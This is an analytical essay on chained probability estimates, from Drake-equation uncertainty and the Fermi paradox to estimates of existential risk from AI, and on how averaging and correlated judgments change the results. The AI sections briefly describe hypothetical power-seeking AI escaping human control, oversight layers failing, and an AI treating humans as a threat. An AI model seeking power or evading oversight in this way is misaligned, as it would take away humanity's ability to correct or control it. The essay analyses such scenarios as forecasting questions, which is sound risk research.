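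"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" argues that nobody knows λVt, the expected number of times life starts on a habitable planet, to within 200 orders of magnitude. The time available, t, could be 10 million years or 10 billion, depending on whether life can start only during some rare geological episode. The volume, V, could be an ocean or a thin film near a source of heat, which adds 20 orders of magnitude or more to the uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty is in λ, the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time. If the first self-copying molecule had to come together by chance, the odds fall exponentially with its length, so uncertainty about the length is uncertainty about the exponent. The paper compares this with a protein that has to find its working shape by trying shapes at random, which would take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because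 evolution selected ones that do, but there was no evolution before life began.

They therefore give λVt a *log-normal distribution*, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They set its median at one event per planet, which they consider an optimistic estimate of how often life arises.

The mean of N is 27 million, which equals the product of the means of the seven distributions. The median is 0.32. N is below 1 in 52% of draws and below 10^-10 in 38%. Someone who used only the mean would estimate the probability of an empty galaxy as e^−27,000,000.

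The table also shows that the 38% depends entirely on the long lower tail of f_l. If every other parameter took its lowest value, their product would still be 10^-5, so N can fall below 10^-10, the threshold for an empty universe, only if f_l is below 10^-5. Sandberg and colleagues also set the other six parameters to the most optimistic values in the literature, with no uncertainty, and still got a 41% chance of an empty galaxy and a 32% chance of an empty observable universe.

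### What the empty sky adds

These figures don't take into account that we haven't seen any other civilizations. To include this, Sandberg and colleagues use Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each value of N by the probability of seeing nothing if that value were true, then rescale the products so they add up to 1. The result depends on what "seeing nothing" rules out.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
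|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization among 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of the starlight in any of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilization has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The searches for signals barely change the result, because they cover a tiny part of the galaxy. The galaxy survey's effect depends on assuming that such engineering has an even chance of being possible and that a civilization has a 1% chance of achieving it. The lack of settlement counts for much more. By most estimates, settling the whole galaxy would take about 10 million years, a small part of its age, so a single civilization that expanded and lasted could have reached us from anywhere in the galaxy at almost any time in the past. But if all civilizations stay home, or if we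 would fail to recognize their settlements, our unsettled neighbourhood is much weaker evidence. Any chance that one of these is true moves the result back toward 52%.

The update lowers the estimate of every parameter, and the least certain one the most. Suppose f is log-uniform between 10^-100 and 1, g is log-uniform between 10^-8 and 1, and we learn that their product is below 10^-8. This rules out 4% of the original probability, all of it where f is above 10^-8. For nearly any value of g, many values of f make the product small enough, so we learn little about g. The median of f falls by a factor of 100 and the median of g by a factor of about 1.2. In the Drake calculation, f_l is like f and L is like g. The evidence in the table lowers the median of f_l by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, and the median of L by a factor of 2 at most.

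The economist Robin Hanson coined the term *Great Filter* for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a visible civilization. If the filter comes early, for example because life rarely starts, we may already be past it. If it comes late, civilizations like ours usually die out or never spread. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that seeing no other civilizations is only weak evidence that we will soon go extinct, because it mostly raises the probability that life is rare. They add that this conclusion would no longer follow if the uncertainty about the early factors shrank below about 7 orders of magnitude, or if f_c turned out to be radically uncertain.

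### Factors that go together

The calculation treats the seven parameters as independent. Sandberg and colleagues considered two possible sources of dependence, life spreading between planets on drifting rock and gamma-ray bursts sterilizing whole regions at once, and found that both had modest effects. That makes sense given their distributions. Correlation would make low values coincide more often, but the six parameters other than f_l span only a few orders of magnitude each, so this adds little to a tail that f_l already stretches over a hundred orders of magnitude. Sandberg's blog post *The Drake equation and correlations* describes spatial dependence. Planets are concentrated in galaxies and clusters, so intelligent life probably is too, unless civilizations are typically hundreds of megaparsecs apart.

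Correlation matters more for the Great Filter. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) examines Hanson and Bostrom's claim that finding alien life would be bad news for us. They argue that if life starts easily and the sky is still empty, a later step must be very hard. The paper uses three parameters: the probability r that a planet develops primitive life, the probability s that primitive life leads to a civilization like ours, and the probability q that such a civilization becomes visible across the universe. Given an empty sky, it calculates how discovering primitive life on one planet changes the expected value of q.

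With independent uniform distributions, finding primitive life lowers the expected value of q, as Hanson and Bostrom say. But a uniform distribution assigns a probability of only 10^-50 to r being below 10^-50, which Verendel and Häggström consider far too confident. They repeated the calculation with independent log-uniform distributions reaching down to 10^-100, and the expected value of q fell again. Then they set the three parameters equal, as they might be if complexity in general arises more easily in some universes than in others. In that case, finding primitive life raised the expected value of q, because it was evidence that we live in a universe where complexity arises easily.

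They consider this last distribution too extreme, but the result still holds when they mix in a small amount of the independent uniform distribution. Nobody can measure how strongly the steps are correlated across possible universes, so even whether a discovery should raise or lower our estimates depends on an assumption about that correlation.

### The dispute over the origin of life

The critic who checked the literature values also objects to the method. Four of the seven parameters are fractions, which cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. Widening the range of a fraction therefore mostly adds low values, so any new source of doubt makes an empty galaxy more probable. If scientists found evidence that life could use many different genetic systems, they might become less certain about f_l and widen its range downward, even though extra routes to life ought to make life more common.

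The objection about genetic systems is good, and a reader who otherwise disagreed strongly with the critic accepted it. It is a reason to think carefully about what each new doubt implies. But another reader pointed out that the asymmetry is real. The paradox exists only if we can be confident that no factor is extremely small, and a lack of evidence that a factor is tiny doesn't justify that confidence.

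The critic then changed f_l to a log-uniform distribution over the range found in the literature, leaving out a few outliers. The probability of being alone in the galaxy stayed at about 50%, but the probability for the observable universe fell to 0.004%. In the critic's preferred version, R is between 1 and 10, every star has planets, and n_e runs from 0.1 to 100 to allow for habitable moons. The other ranges are 0.01 to 1 for f_l, 0.0001 to 1 for f_i, 0.1 to 1 for f_c, and 1,000 to 10 billion years for L. The probability of being alone is then about 6% for the galaxy and effectively zero for the observable universe.

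That zero follows from the ranges, because their lowest values multiply to 10^-5 and no draw can bring N near 10^-10. L also becomes the least certain parameter, so an empty sky would mainly be evidence against long-lived civilizations and would no longer reassure us about our future.

The disagreement is about whether f_l could be far below 0.01. The critic's floor comes partly from an analysis of how soon life appeared on Earth, which concluded with 95% confidence that the probability of life arising on a similar planet in a similar time is at least 13%. One reply was that this analysis began with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which already gave only a 0.1% chance to probabilities below 0.001. The early appearance of life then favoured the hypothesis that life always starts quickly, but by less than 2 to 1 over any alternative, so most of the floor came from the starting assumption.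 Another reader argued that a floor of 0.01 would require knowing that a fairly short RNA chain can copy itself, or that many different chains can. Either might be true, but nobody has shown that either is.

Hanson argues that there is a limit to how rare life can be if it needed many hard steps. Suppose it needed ten, each with a probability proportional to the size of a planet's biosphere. A planet with 64 times Earth's volume would then be 64^10 times as likely to complete them all, and we should be surprised to find ourselves on a planet as small as Earth. But if life needed only one extremely hard step, large planets would have a much smaller advantage, and f_l could still be tiny.

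Other readers argued that the paradox disappears even with the critic's ranges. The median of N is then about 10,000. If that many civilizations were spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light years across, they would be roughly 900 light years apart, and we could pick up radio emissions like our own only within 59 light years. This would explain why we have detected no signals, but not why we see no settlement. One reader thought that, with numbers that high, some early civilization from another galaxy should have reached us by now.

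### Fractions that are probably near 0 or near 1

A 1968 argument by the physicist Edwin Jaynes gives an independent reason to expect f_l to be either very small or close to 1. Jaynes imagined testing whether an unknown compound dissolves in each of many beakers of water. Before trying any of them, one should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of the beakers or in nearly none. It would dissolve in about half only if it were so close to the threshold for dissolving that small differences in temperature or pressure between beakers decided the result.

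The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already proposed a distribution with this shape in 1932. The *Haldane prior* gives a fraction F a probability density proportional to 1/(F(1 − F)), which is lowest at one half and rises steeply toward both ends. Jaynes preferred a less extreme version that takes the square root of this expression. If the same reasoning is applied to planets instead of beakers, life would start on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any.

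A simplified Drake equation leads to the same distribution. Imagine a fixed number of places where a civilization could exist. Civilizations appear in each empty place at some rate and die out in each occupied one at another rate, and x is the first rate divided by the second. When appearances balance deaths, the occupied fraction is

F = x / (1 + x)

Solving for x gives x = F/(1 − F), and the derivative of ln x with respect to F is 1/(F(1 − F)), so F has the Haldane prior if x is log-uniform. If x is log-uniform between 10^-10 and 10^10, the probability that F is between about 9% and 91% is only 10%, because x must then be between 0.1 and 10, which covers two of the twenty orders of magnitude.

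For civilizations, our observations count strongly against the upper end. We see no sign that civilizations fill the galaxy, and Earth had no technology for nearly all of its history. We can then expect a search for signals to succeed only if x falls in the narrow band where civilizations are common enough to find but have not filled the galaxy. The exception is if civilizations rarely arise but settle everything around them when they do, and we live in a region they haven't reached yet. For simple life the upper end remains open, since we have hardly started to look.

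The distribution that Sandberg and colleagues use for f_l has this shape too. Only about 1% of its draws fall between 0.1 and 0.9, so it is close to Alexander's coin. The critic's log-uniform range from 0.01 to 1 excludes values below 0.01 by assumption. But Jaynes's argument doesn't determine how far below 0.01 the distribution should extend, and the probability that we are alone depends heavily on that.

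The physicist Max Tegmark treated the average distance between civilizations as log-uniform and set no upper limit on it. Only six orders of magnitude separate the size of our galaxy from the size of the observable universe, so he concluded that two civilizations are unlikely to share an observable universe. Brian Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) instead uses a bounded distribution, spread evenly over the logarithm of the exponent of the probability of intelligence, and puts the chance of aliens in the observable universe at 18%. This figure ranges from 1.4% to 47% depending on the smallest allowed probability of intelligence and the number of times it can appear on a planet.

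### Counting humanity as evidence

We know of one civilization, our own, but most authors have followed the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued that our existence tells us nothing about how easily life starts, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it did. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek 2026) counts humanity as evidence. It relies on Daniel Whitmire's argument that one should judge evidence by how probable it was beforehand. For example, someone who sees a coin land heads many times in a row should suspect that it has two heads, even though the run has already happened.

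If n is the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^−n. This probability is 5% when n is 0.051, so smaller values of n are rejected at 95% confidence. The corresponding lower limit for a single galaxy is 8 × 10^-13.

They then reran the calculation of Sandberg and colleagues. Before applying the limit, they got a 48% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and 26% that we are alone in the observable universe, compared with the original 52% and 38%. They attribute the gap to the unusually flat tail of the original distribution. Both of their figures match a calculation that reads the standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, which makes it about 22 orders of magnitude instead of 50 orders of magnitude. If they made this error, their tail is less than half as wide as the one they meant to reproduce.

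With the limit, the 48% falls to 32% and the 26% falls to 2.4%. Nearly all of the probability of an empty universe came from values of n so low that our own existence would have been extremely unlikely. An expected number above 1 doesn't guarantee that anyone else exists. If n is exactly 1, the probability that anyone else exists, given that we do, is 42%.

This all depends on whether our existence counts as evidence, which Baak and Snoek acknowledge is disputed. The person watching the coin would still have been there if it had landed tails, but nobody would have been here to notice a lifeless Earth. For this reason, Verendel and Häggström don't count our existence as evidence, though they note that the question remains open. It seems to depend on which of two rules we use to reason about our own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, a person reasons as if she were randomly chosen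 from all the observers who actually exist. Under the *self-indication assumption*, the fact that she exists also favours hypotheses with more observers. We can't tell which rule to use from a distribution over the Drake parameters, and the choice could change the answer for the observable universe by more than 20 percentage points.

### How far away they would be

The Drake equation counts civilizations anywhere in the galaxy, including those too far away to detect. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) calculates the probability that a signal from within 500 light years would have reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which we could have received one. In its model, a planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive signals. It can also fall back to an earlier stage.

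Spahn and Teufl first used single values based on Earth's history, and guessed where that history gave no guidance. They assumed that life took 500 million years to start and another 4 billion to become intelligent, that 20% of stars had a habitable planet, and that a Space Age lasted 1,000 years. These values gave a probability of contact of 0.23. When they lowered the chance of intelligent or Space Age life falling back, from 10% to 1%, their upper bound on the probability of contact rose to 1. Cutting the Space Age to 100 years then brought the bound down to 0.43. They concluded that no single set of values could give a meaningful answer, and drew 100,000 random sets instead.

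The results clustered near 0 and near 1. When 10% of stars had a habitable planet, the median probability of contact was under 0.07, and when 60% did, it was under 0.416. When the draws were restricted to planets that developed about as slowly as Earth, the median was under 0.034 across all the habitability values tested. The paper describes the probability of contact as strikingly low.

That claim needs the mean over the draws, not the median, because the mean is the probability that a signal would have reached us, and the many draws near 1 make it much higher than the median. Their results still support a weaker conclusion. With 10% of stars habitable, the probability of contact was at most 5% in 45% of the draws, so the probability of hearing nothing was at least 95% in those draws and at least 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%, over all the draws. This holds even though their range for the time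 life takes to start covers only four orders of magnitude, far less than the tail that Sandberg and colleagues gave to f_l.

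## Estimates of AI catastrophe built from a chain of probabilities

Sandberg and colleagues needed distributions because they were asking about billions of stars that share the same uncertain factors. An AI catastrophe would happen to humanity once, and the probability of a single event can be calculated by multiplying the means of the uncertain factors if they are independent.

A 2022 essay applied the method of Sandberg and colleagues to AI catastrophe, and the estimated risk fell from 18.7% to 1.6%. Nearly all of the fall came from the choice of average.

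### Carlsmith's six steps

The essay started from a calculation that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in 2021 in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion, and that plan with an accurate understanding of what gaining power would do for them. He split the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

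| Step | Credence |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
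| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Each credence already assumes the steps before it, so multiplying them is correct, and being unsure about one of them doesn't change the answer.

The estimate needs to change as the steps come true. Someone who now regards the first step as certain gets 7.9% by multiplying the other five credences, which were already conditional on that step. The way it came true, for example much sooner than 2070, may also be a reason to change those credences.

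### Combining 42 people's answers

Bates entered *Dissolving AI Risk* in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. It put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said that moving to 3% would be a major change.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that Bates assumed someone would build AGI, set no deadline for the catastrophe, and distinguished an AI that escapes human control from one that people deliberately use to do harm.

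For each step, Bates combined the answers using the *geometric mean of odds*. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n answers, and converts the result back into a probability. Multiplying the six combined answers gave 18.7%.

Bates then combined different people's answers at random, as Sandberg and colleagues had done with the published Drake guesses, and multiplied them in sets of six to get 5,000 products. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline result was their geometric mean of odds, 1.6%.

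Bates attributes the many low products to the fact that a high answer in a chain cannot make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% does not raise the result. This correctly explains why the typical product is small, but it does not account for the mean, which the occasional very high products pull up.

### Which average to bet on

The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.65%. One reader predicted that multiplying the mean answers to the six questions would give almost the same number, and Bates found that it gave 9.74%. The mean of a product is the product of the means, so the 5,000 draws weren't needed to find the mean. The small difference comes from missing answers and sampling error.

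The Future Fund defined its probabilities as the odds at which it would be willing to bet. Another reader used coins to show why calculating such odds requires the arithmetic mean. Suppose you win $80 if a fair coin and a bent coin both land heads, and lose $20 otherwise. The bent coin lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you consider the two equally likely. Your chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%.

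The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 9%, which implies an average loss of $11. Someone who played many times, with a new bent coin each time, would win a quarter of the games, so 25% is right and using the geometric mean would make them refuse a good bet.

The geometric mean of odds does have a legitimate use in combining the opinions of several forecasters. In an arithmetic mean, 99% and 99.99% count as nearly the same opinion, although a forecaster who says 99.99% thinks failure is about a hundred times less likely than one who says 99%. If three people say 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the arithmetic mean is 83% and the geometric mean of odds is 99%. In two large tests on real forecasts, the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean or the median.

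However, each of the 5,000 products is a possible value of the risk, not a forecaster's estimate. It joins one person's view of the first step to another's view of the second, and possibly gives a value that nobody in the survey believed. Someone who prefers to combine people's estimates with the geometric mean of odds should apply it to the 42 answers to each question and then multiply, which gives 18.7%. Someone who prefers the arithmetic mean gets 9.7% by the same procedure. Neither has a reason to report 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe.

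The 1.6% also depended on a few very low answers. At a reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. In a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, all 44 who answered gave a figure above 1.6%. Bates replied that nearly everyone who had worked on the Drake equation was wrong too. That comparison doesn't help much, because they were wrong about the probability of an empty galaxy, which can't be calculated from the means of the factors alone.

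Bates conceded having only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. Bates considered the distribution the important part of the essay, and any summary number leaves out some of the information in it.

### Optimists who are optimistic about everything

Picking each answer from a different person assumes that a person's answers to different questions are independent. One reader objected with the example of two forecasters whom we trust equally. The optimist gives every step 10%, so her probability of catastrophe is one in a million. The pessimist gives every step 99%, so his is about 94%. If one of them is right and we don't know which, our probability should be the average of the two, or 47%.

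Mixing their answers gives a very different result. Each step then has a mean of 54.5%, and six of those multiply to 2.6%. Taking the geometric mean of odds of the two totals gives 0.4%, and doing both gives 0.1%. The same four calculations for the survey, with each person's six answers either kept together or mixed with other people's, give:

| | Survey, kept together | Survey, mixed | Two forecasters, kept together | Two forecasters, mixed |
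|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.6% | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Which column to use depends on why people disagree. If the pessimist is gloomy about every step because of one underlying belief, such as that AI will become powerful very suddenly, learning that she was wrong about the first step should make us trust her less about the others. Her answers are correlated, like the results of the two launches of a rocket whose design is either sound or flawed. If people instead make independent mistakes on each question, mixing their answers is reasonable and may cancel some of the errors.

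Bates defended the mixing with a table of correlations between the answers. It showed more correlations than chance would produce, but most involved the question of how hard it is to align AI, meaning to give it goals that don't conflict with ours. Bates also merged some of the steps, leaving four, and the geometric mean hardly changed.

The pattern of low answers seems to fit independence less well. Five people gave one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, for a total of 19 low answers out of roughly 250. If these had been spread at random, we would expect about 0.3 people to have given three or more, but three people did.

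Bates eventually accepted that mixing might have cut the result roughly in half, but didn't think this invalidated the result, given that the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. For the contest the error was large, because correcting it would move the estimate from below the Future Fund's 15% to above it.

### What the distribution could be used for

Bates's best argument for looking beyond the mean is an example about house fires. Suppose the houses in a neighbourhood have an average 10% risk of fire each year, because an electrician called Smith wired some of them badly. The risk is 50% for a house that Smith wired and 1% for any other. An owner should find out who wired her house, then replace the wiring if it was Smith or stop paying for expensive insurance if it wasn't, rather than settle for precautions that suit a 10% risk.

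Bates likewise advises funders to prepare for both a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and to spend much more on finding out which we are in. According to the survey, the most useful question is whether humanity could contain an AI that was trying to take power. This is the value-of-information argument again, and it is sound whenever there is something to find out.

An inspector can check the wiring, but the survey doesn't identify anything similar to check about AI. One reader imagined two respondents who both answer 50%. One believes that something like a coin toss in 2040 will decide whether we survive, so no research before then could move her from 50%. The other thinks aligning AI is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, so research could change her estimate a great deal. The survey records 50% for both, so the spread of its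 42 answers shows how much people disagree but not how much anyone could learn.

Another reader pointed out that a single risk can be split in many ways. A 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball could be an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk. It could also be a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. To choose between these descriptions, we need to say what is already settled and what our actions can still change.

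Suppose a quarter of respondents think that building aligned AI will be easy and the rest think it will be nearly impossible. If they disagree about a technical fact, safety work would be wasted whichever group is right. But they may disagree about whether anybody will be able to build AGI or only a few careful companies, and governments could influence who can. The distribution has the same shape in both cases, so a funder can't tell from it whether the work is worth paying for.

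### The multiple-stage fallacy

Long chains also have a bad reputation for a reason unrelated to averages. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2016 as the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists the stages that must happen before some outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a very small probability for something that wasn't so improbable.

Yudkowsky's example was Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave each one 50%, which made his chance of the nomination about 2%. After Trump got through the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low figure at the start might have been reasonable. He objected that Silver had apparently judged the later stages without imagining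 a world in which Trump had already won the earlier ones.

He thinks this mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know that the probabilities should be conditional, because imagining that a surprising thing has happened changes our beliefs less than seeing it happen. He also argues that people overlook alternative routes to the outcome, which make some of the listed stages unnecessary, and that they prefer middling probabilities.

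The preference for middling numbers has a larger effect as the list gets longer. Suppose a claim has a probability of 90% and somebody divides it into 24 parts, all of which must be true. The parts must then average about 99.6%, each given the ones before it. A person who considers 95% a bold estimate and assigns it to every part will get 29% for the whole claim.

Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of stages to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely, and that he would like to see more examples of the method succeeding or failing before anybody called it a fallacy.

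One reader explained how Kaufman could still have gone wrong. Kaufman had estimated about a 3% chance that all the early stages, in which a person is frozen and stays frozen, would go well. If they did, something surprising must have happened, perhaps cryonics becoming popular and well funded. Somebody would then also be more likely to develop the technology for revival, so several later stages would deserve better odds than they seem to today. Checking dozens of stages for effects like this is very hard.

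None of this makes it wrong to multiply conditional probabilities. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, reported that its best forecasters routinely split questions into stages and did well. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that multiple-stage fallacies were a concern for his estimate, but added that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold.

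The choice of which outcome to break into steps also matters. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith asked how we might fail to avoid catastrophe rather than how we would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought this framing would push Carlsmith and his readers toward low estimates. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a similar concern, describing catastrophe as what happens by default unless several things go right.

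This effect could be large. Someone who gives 50% to every question will put the risk of catastrophe below 2% if six things all have to go wrong to cause it, and above 98% if six things all have to go right to prevent it.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that the same mistake can make an estimate too high when people list alternative routes. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance, the probability of at least one is 40%. If someone gives each route 20% because that still sounds modest, the probability is 89%.

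People still argue about AI risk by multiplying probabilities. About ten years after Yudkowsky's post, a blogger split the case for catastrophe into five stages and arrived at a low number. A critic replied that even five stages with a 90% chance each would give only 59%, and five with 80% about one in three. This shows how quickly the product shrinks, but it doesn't show that the blogger's numbers were wrong. To show that, a critic needs to find a stage that isn't necessary, or one the blogger estimated without assuming that the earlier stages had happened.

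### When the order of events matters

A chain of steps doesn't account for timing. Bates used the survey again in a second essay, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, to test whether timing matters. The new model has three possible outcomes, and whichever happens first rules out the others. An AI may escape control and cause a catastrophe, researchers may find a way of aligning AI that removes that risk, or something else may happen, such as a pandemic or a permanent dictatorship.

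The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates calculated it, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. With these point estimates, alignment is solved three to six years too late. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe. When Bates drew the dates at random from people's answers, the probability of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Bates kept the probability of each step fixed at its mean, so the fall came entirely from adding dates to the model.

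Here, unlike in the first essay, the spread changes the betting probability. Whether one date comes before another is a yes-or-no question whose answer flips at a threshold instead of changing in proportion to the dates, so the average date of each event is not enough to work out how often one comes first. Part of the missing risk moved to other disasters, so the fall in risk is not all good news.

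The size of the effect depends on the model, and Bates lists several doubtful assumptions behind it. The model treats the solution to alignment as a single event that ends the danger, though progress might come in stages. It also assumes that the solution mainly needs time, though researchers might instead lack money or expertise. The race makes a bigger difference if AGI arrives later. Moving its invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to solve the problem.

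### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival instead. They describe four layers of protection and suppose that humanity survives if any one of them works:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
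- *Oversight*: we can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

The probability of destruction is the probability that the first layer fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. The paper considers the next few thousand years and counts a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction, so its results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's figure for 2070. It works out the answer for several imaginary people:

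| Chance that each layer works, if the earlier ones fail | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% for every layer | 0.01% |
| 50% for every layer | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 47.9% |
| 10% for every layer | 65.6% |

The optimist in the top row and the pessimist in the bottom row differ by a factor of nine about how likely each layer is to fail. Multiplied over four layers, this becomes a factor of 6,561 in the probability of destruction. Someone who gives each layer between 5% and 25% ends up with a range from 32% to 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower end, which looks like a slip, since 0.75^4 is 0.32.)

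A person who gives the optimist and the pessimist an even chance of being right should set her probability of destruction at the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, which is 32.8%. The 50% row, which gives 6.25%, isn't a fair compromise between them, for the same reason that mixing the survey answers went wrong. She gets 6.25% only if she thinks that the optimist could be right about one layer and the pessimist about the next.

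Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, and their main argument doesn't need a precise number for any layer. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us. Then there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist, and the risk can stay below 5% only if alignment or oversight would work more than 75% of the time. They think their objections to both make that confidence hard to justify. A critic who wants a lower figure has to say which layer deserves more trust, which is easier to argue about than the total risk.

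### Layers that fail together and layers nobody thought of

The philosopher Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but doubts that 50% is a neutral value for every layer. The best way to oversee a powerful AI may be to use another AI, which works only if that one is aligned. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment, those methods are useless once alignment has failed, and the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The probability of destruction then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If another share of the methods depends on a successful ban, the probability of destruction rises to 10.4%.

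The original formula already uses the chance that oversight works *given* that the other layers have failed, so Grossi objects to the number used for that chance and not to the multiplication. Yudkowsky found the same mistake in Silver's forecast, which judged a later stage as if the earlier ones had not happened. In both cases, the mistake makes the final outcome look too unlikely. Grossi's own figures are only illustrations, because they come from giving equal probability to every kind of oversight on the list, and a different list would give different figures. Grossi acknowledges that this way of assigning probabilities is controversial.

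Grossi also argues that trying one layer can weaken another. After a frightening accident, governments might try to ban AI research, and funding for AI safety might disappear along with the rest. If the ban then failed and a powerful AI emerged anyway, perhaps by improving itself, we would have only outdated methods for controlling it. The AI might also learn that humans had tried to prevent its existence, and treat them as a threat. The chance that oversight works therefore depends on whether a ban was tried and failed or was never tried, and the four-layer model doesn't distinguish the two cases.

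Some routes to survival may be missing from the list. Adding a fifth layer for unknown ones, with a 50% chance of working, halves the risk to 3.1%. But if that layer is really four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk drops to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many unknown possibilities there are, so Grossi doubts that anyone can give a sensible number or range for the total risk.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree with the philosopher Leonard Dung that their estimate is an upper bound because it leaves out some routes to survival. They also accept a fifth survival story, in which aligned AIs keep misaligned ones in check. But they doubt that the overestimate is large, and compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. If you list illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels, the friend could still stay away for some other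 reason, but usually the reason will be on your list.

The comparison works for parties because we have all seen many people miss them and know the usual reasons. Nobody has watched a civilization live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI, so there is much less reason to think the list is nearly complete. The estimate is also an upper bound only if the four listed layers' chances of working are not set too high, and Grossi argues that 50% may well be too high for oversight.

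## What the fraction of civilizations interested in running simulations refers to

Each of the four layers in the survival stories either works or fails, so a survivor could eventually find out which one had saved us. The parameter f_I in Bostrom's simulation argument, the fraction of posthuman civilizations interested in running simulations, should also be a fact that someone with enough information could look up, like the share of bicycles at a railway station with a flat tyre. But we know what a flat tyre is and how many bicycles to check. Nobody can yet say what counts as a posthuman civilization or as being interested, how many such civilizations there are, or whether their number is finite. Unlike flat tyres, civilizations may also all be interested, or all uninterested, for the same reason.

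### Where interest begins

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also counts a civilization as interested if some of its members want to run ancestor simulations and can afford "a significant number" of them. He doesn't specify the number. Suppose there are 100 posthuman civilizations, of which one runs a billion ancestor simulations, nine run 1,000 each and 90 run none. The value of f_I then depends on the threshold:

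| Simulations needed to count as interested | f_I | N_I | f_I × N_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100,000,900 | 10,000,090 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | nothing to average | 0 |

Moving the threshold from one simulation to a million divides f_I by ten and multiplies N_I by almost exactly ten. The product hardly changes because it approximates the average number of simulations per posthuman civilization, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Bostrom calls this average N, and here it is 10,000,090. The bottom row gives the wrong product because its threshold excludes the civilization that runs nearly all the simulations. Any threshold works as long as the civilizations below it account for a small share of the simulations, so f_I affects the argument only in combination with N_I.

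The same trade-off applies when it is unclear whether a civilization counts as interested. Suppose its people want to run simulations but its laws reliably stop them. Counting it as interested lowers N_I, because it runs no simulations, and not counting it lowers f_I, so the product is the same either way.

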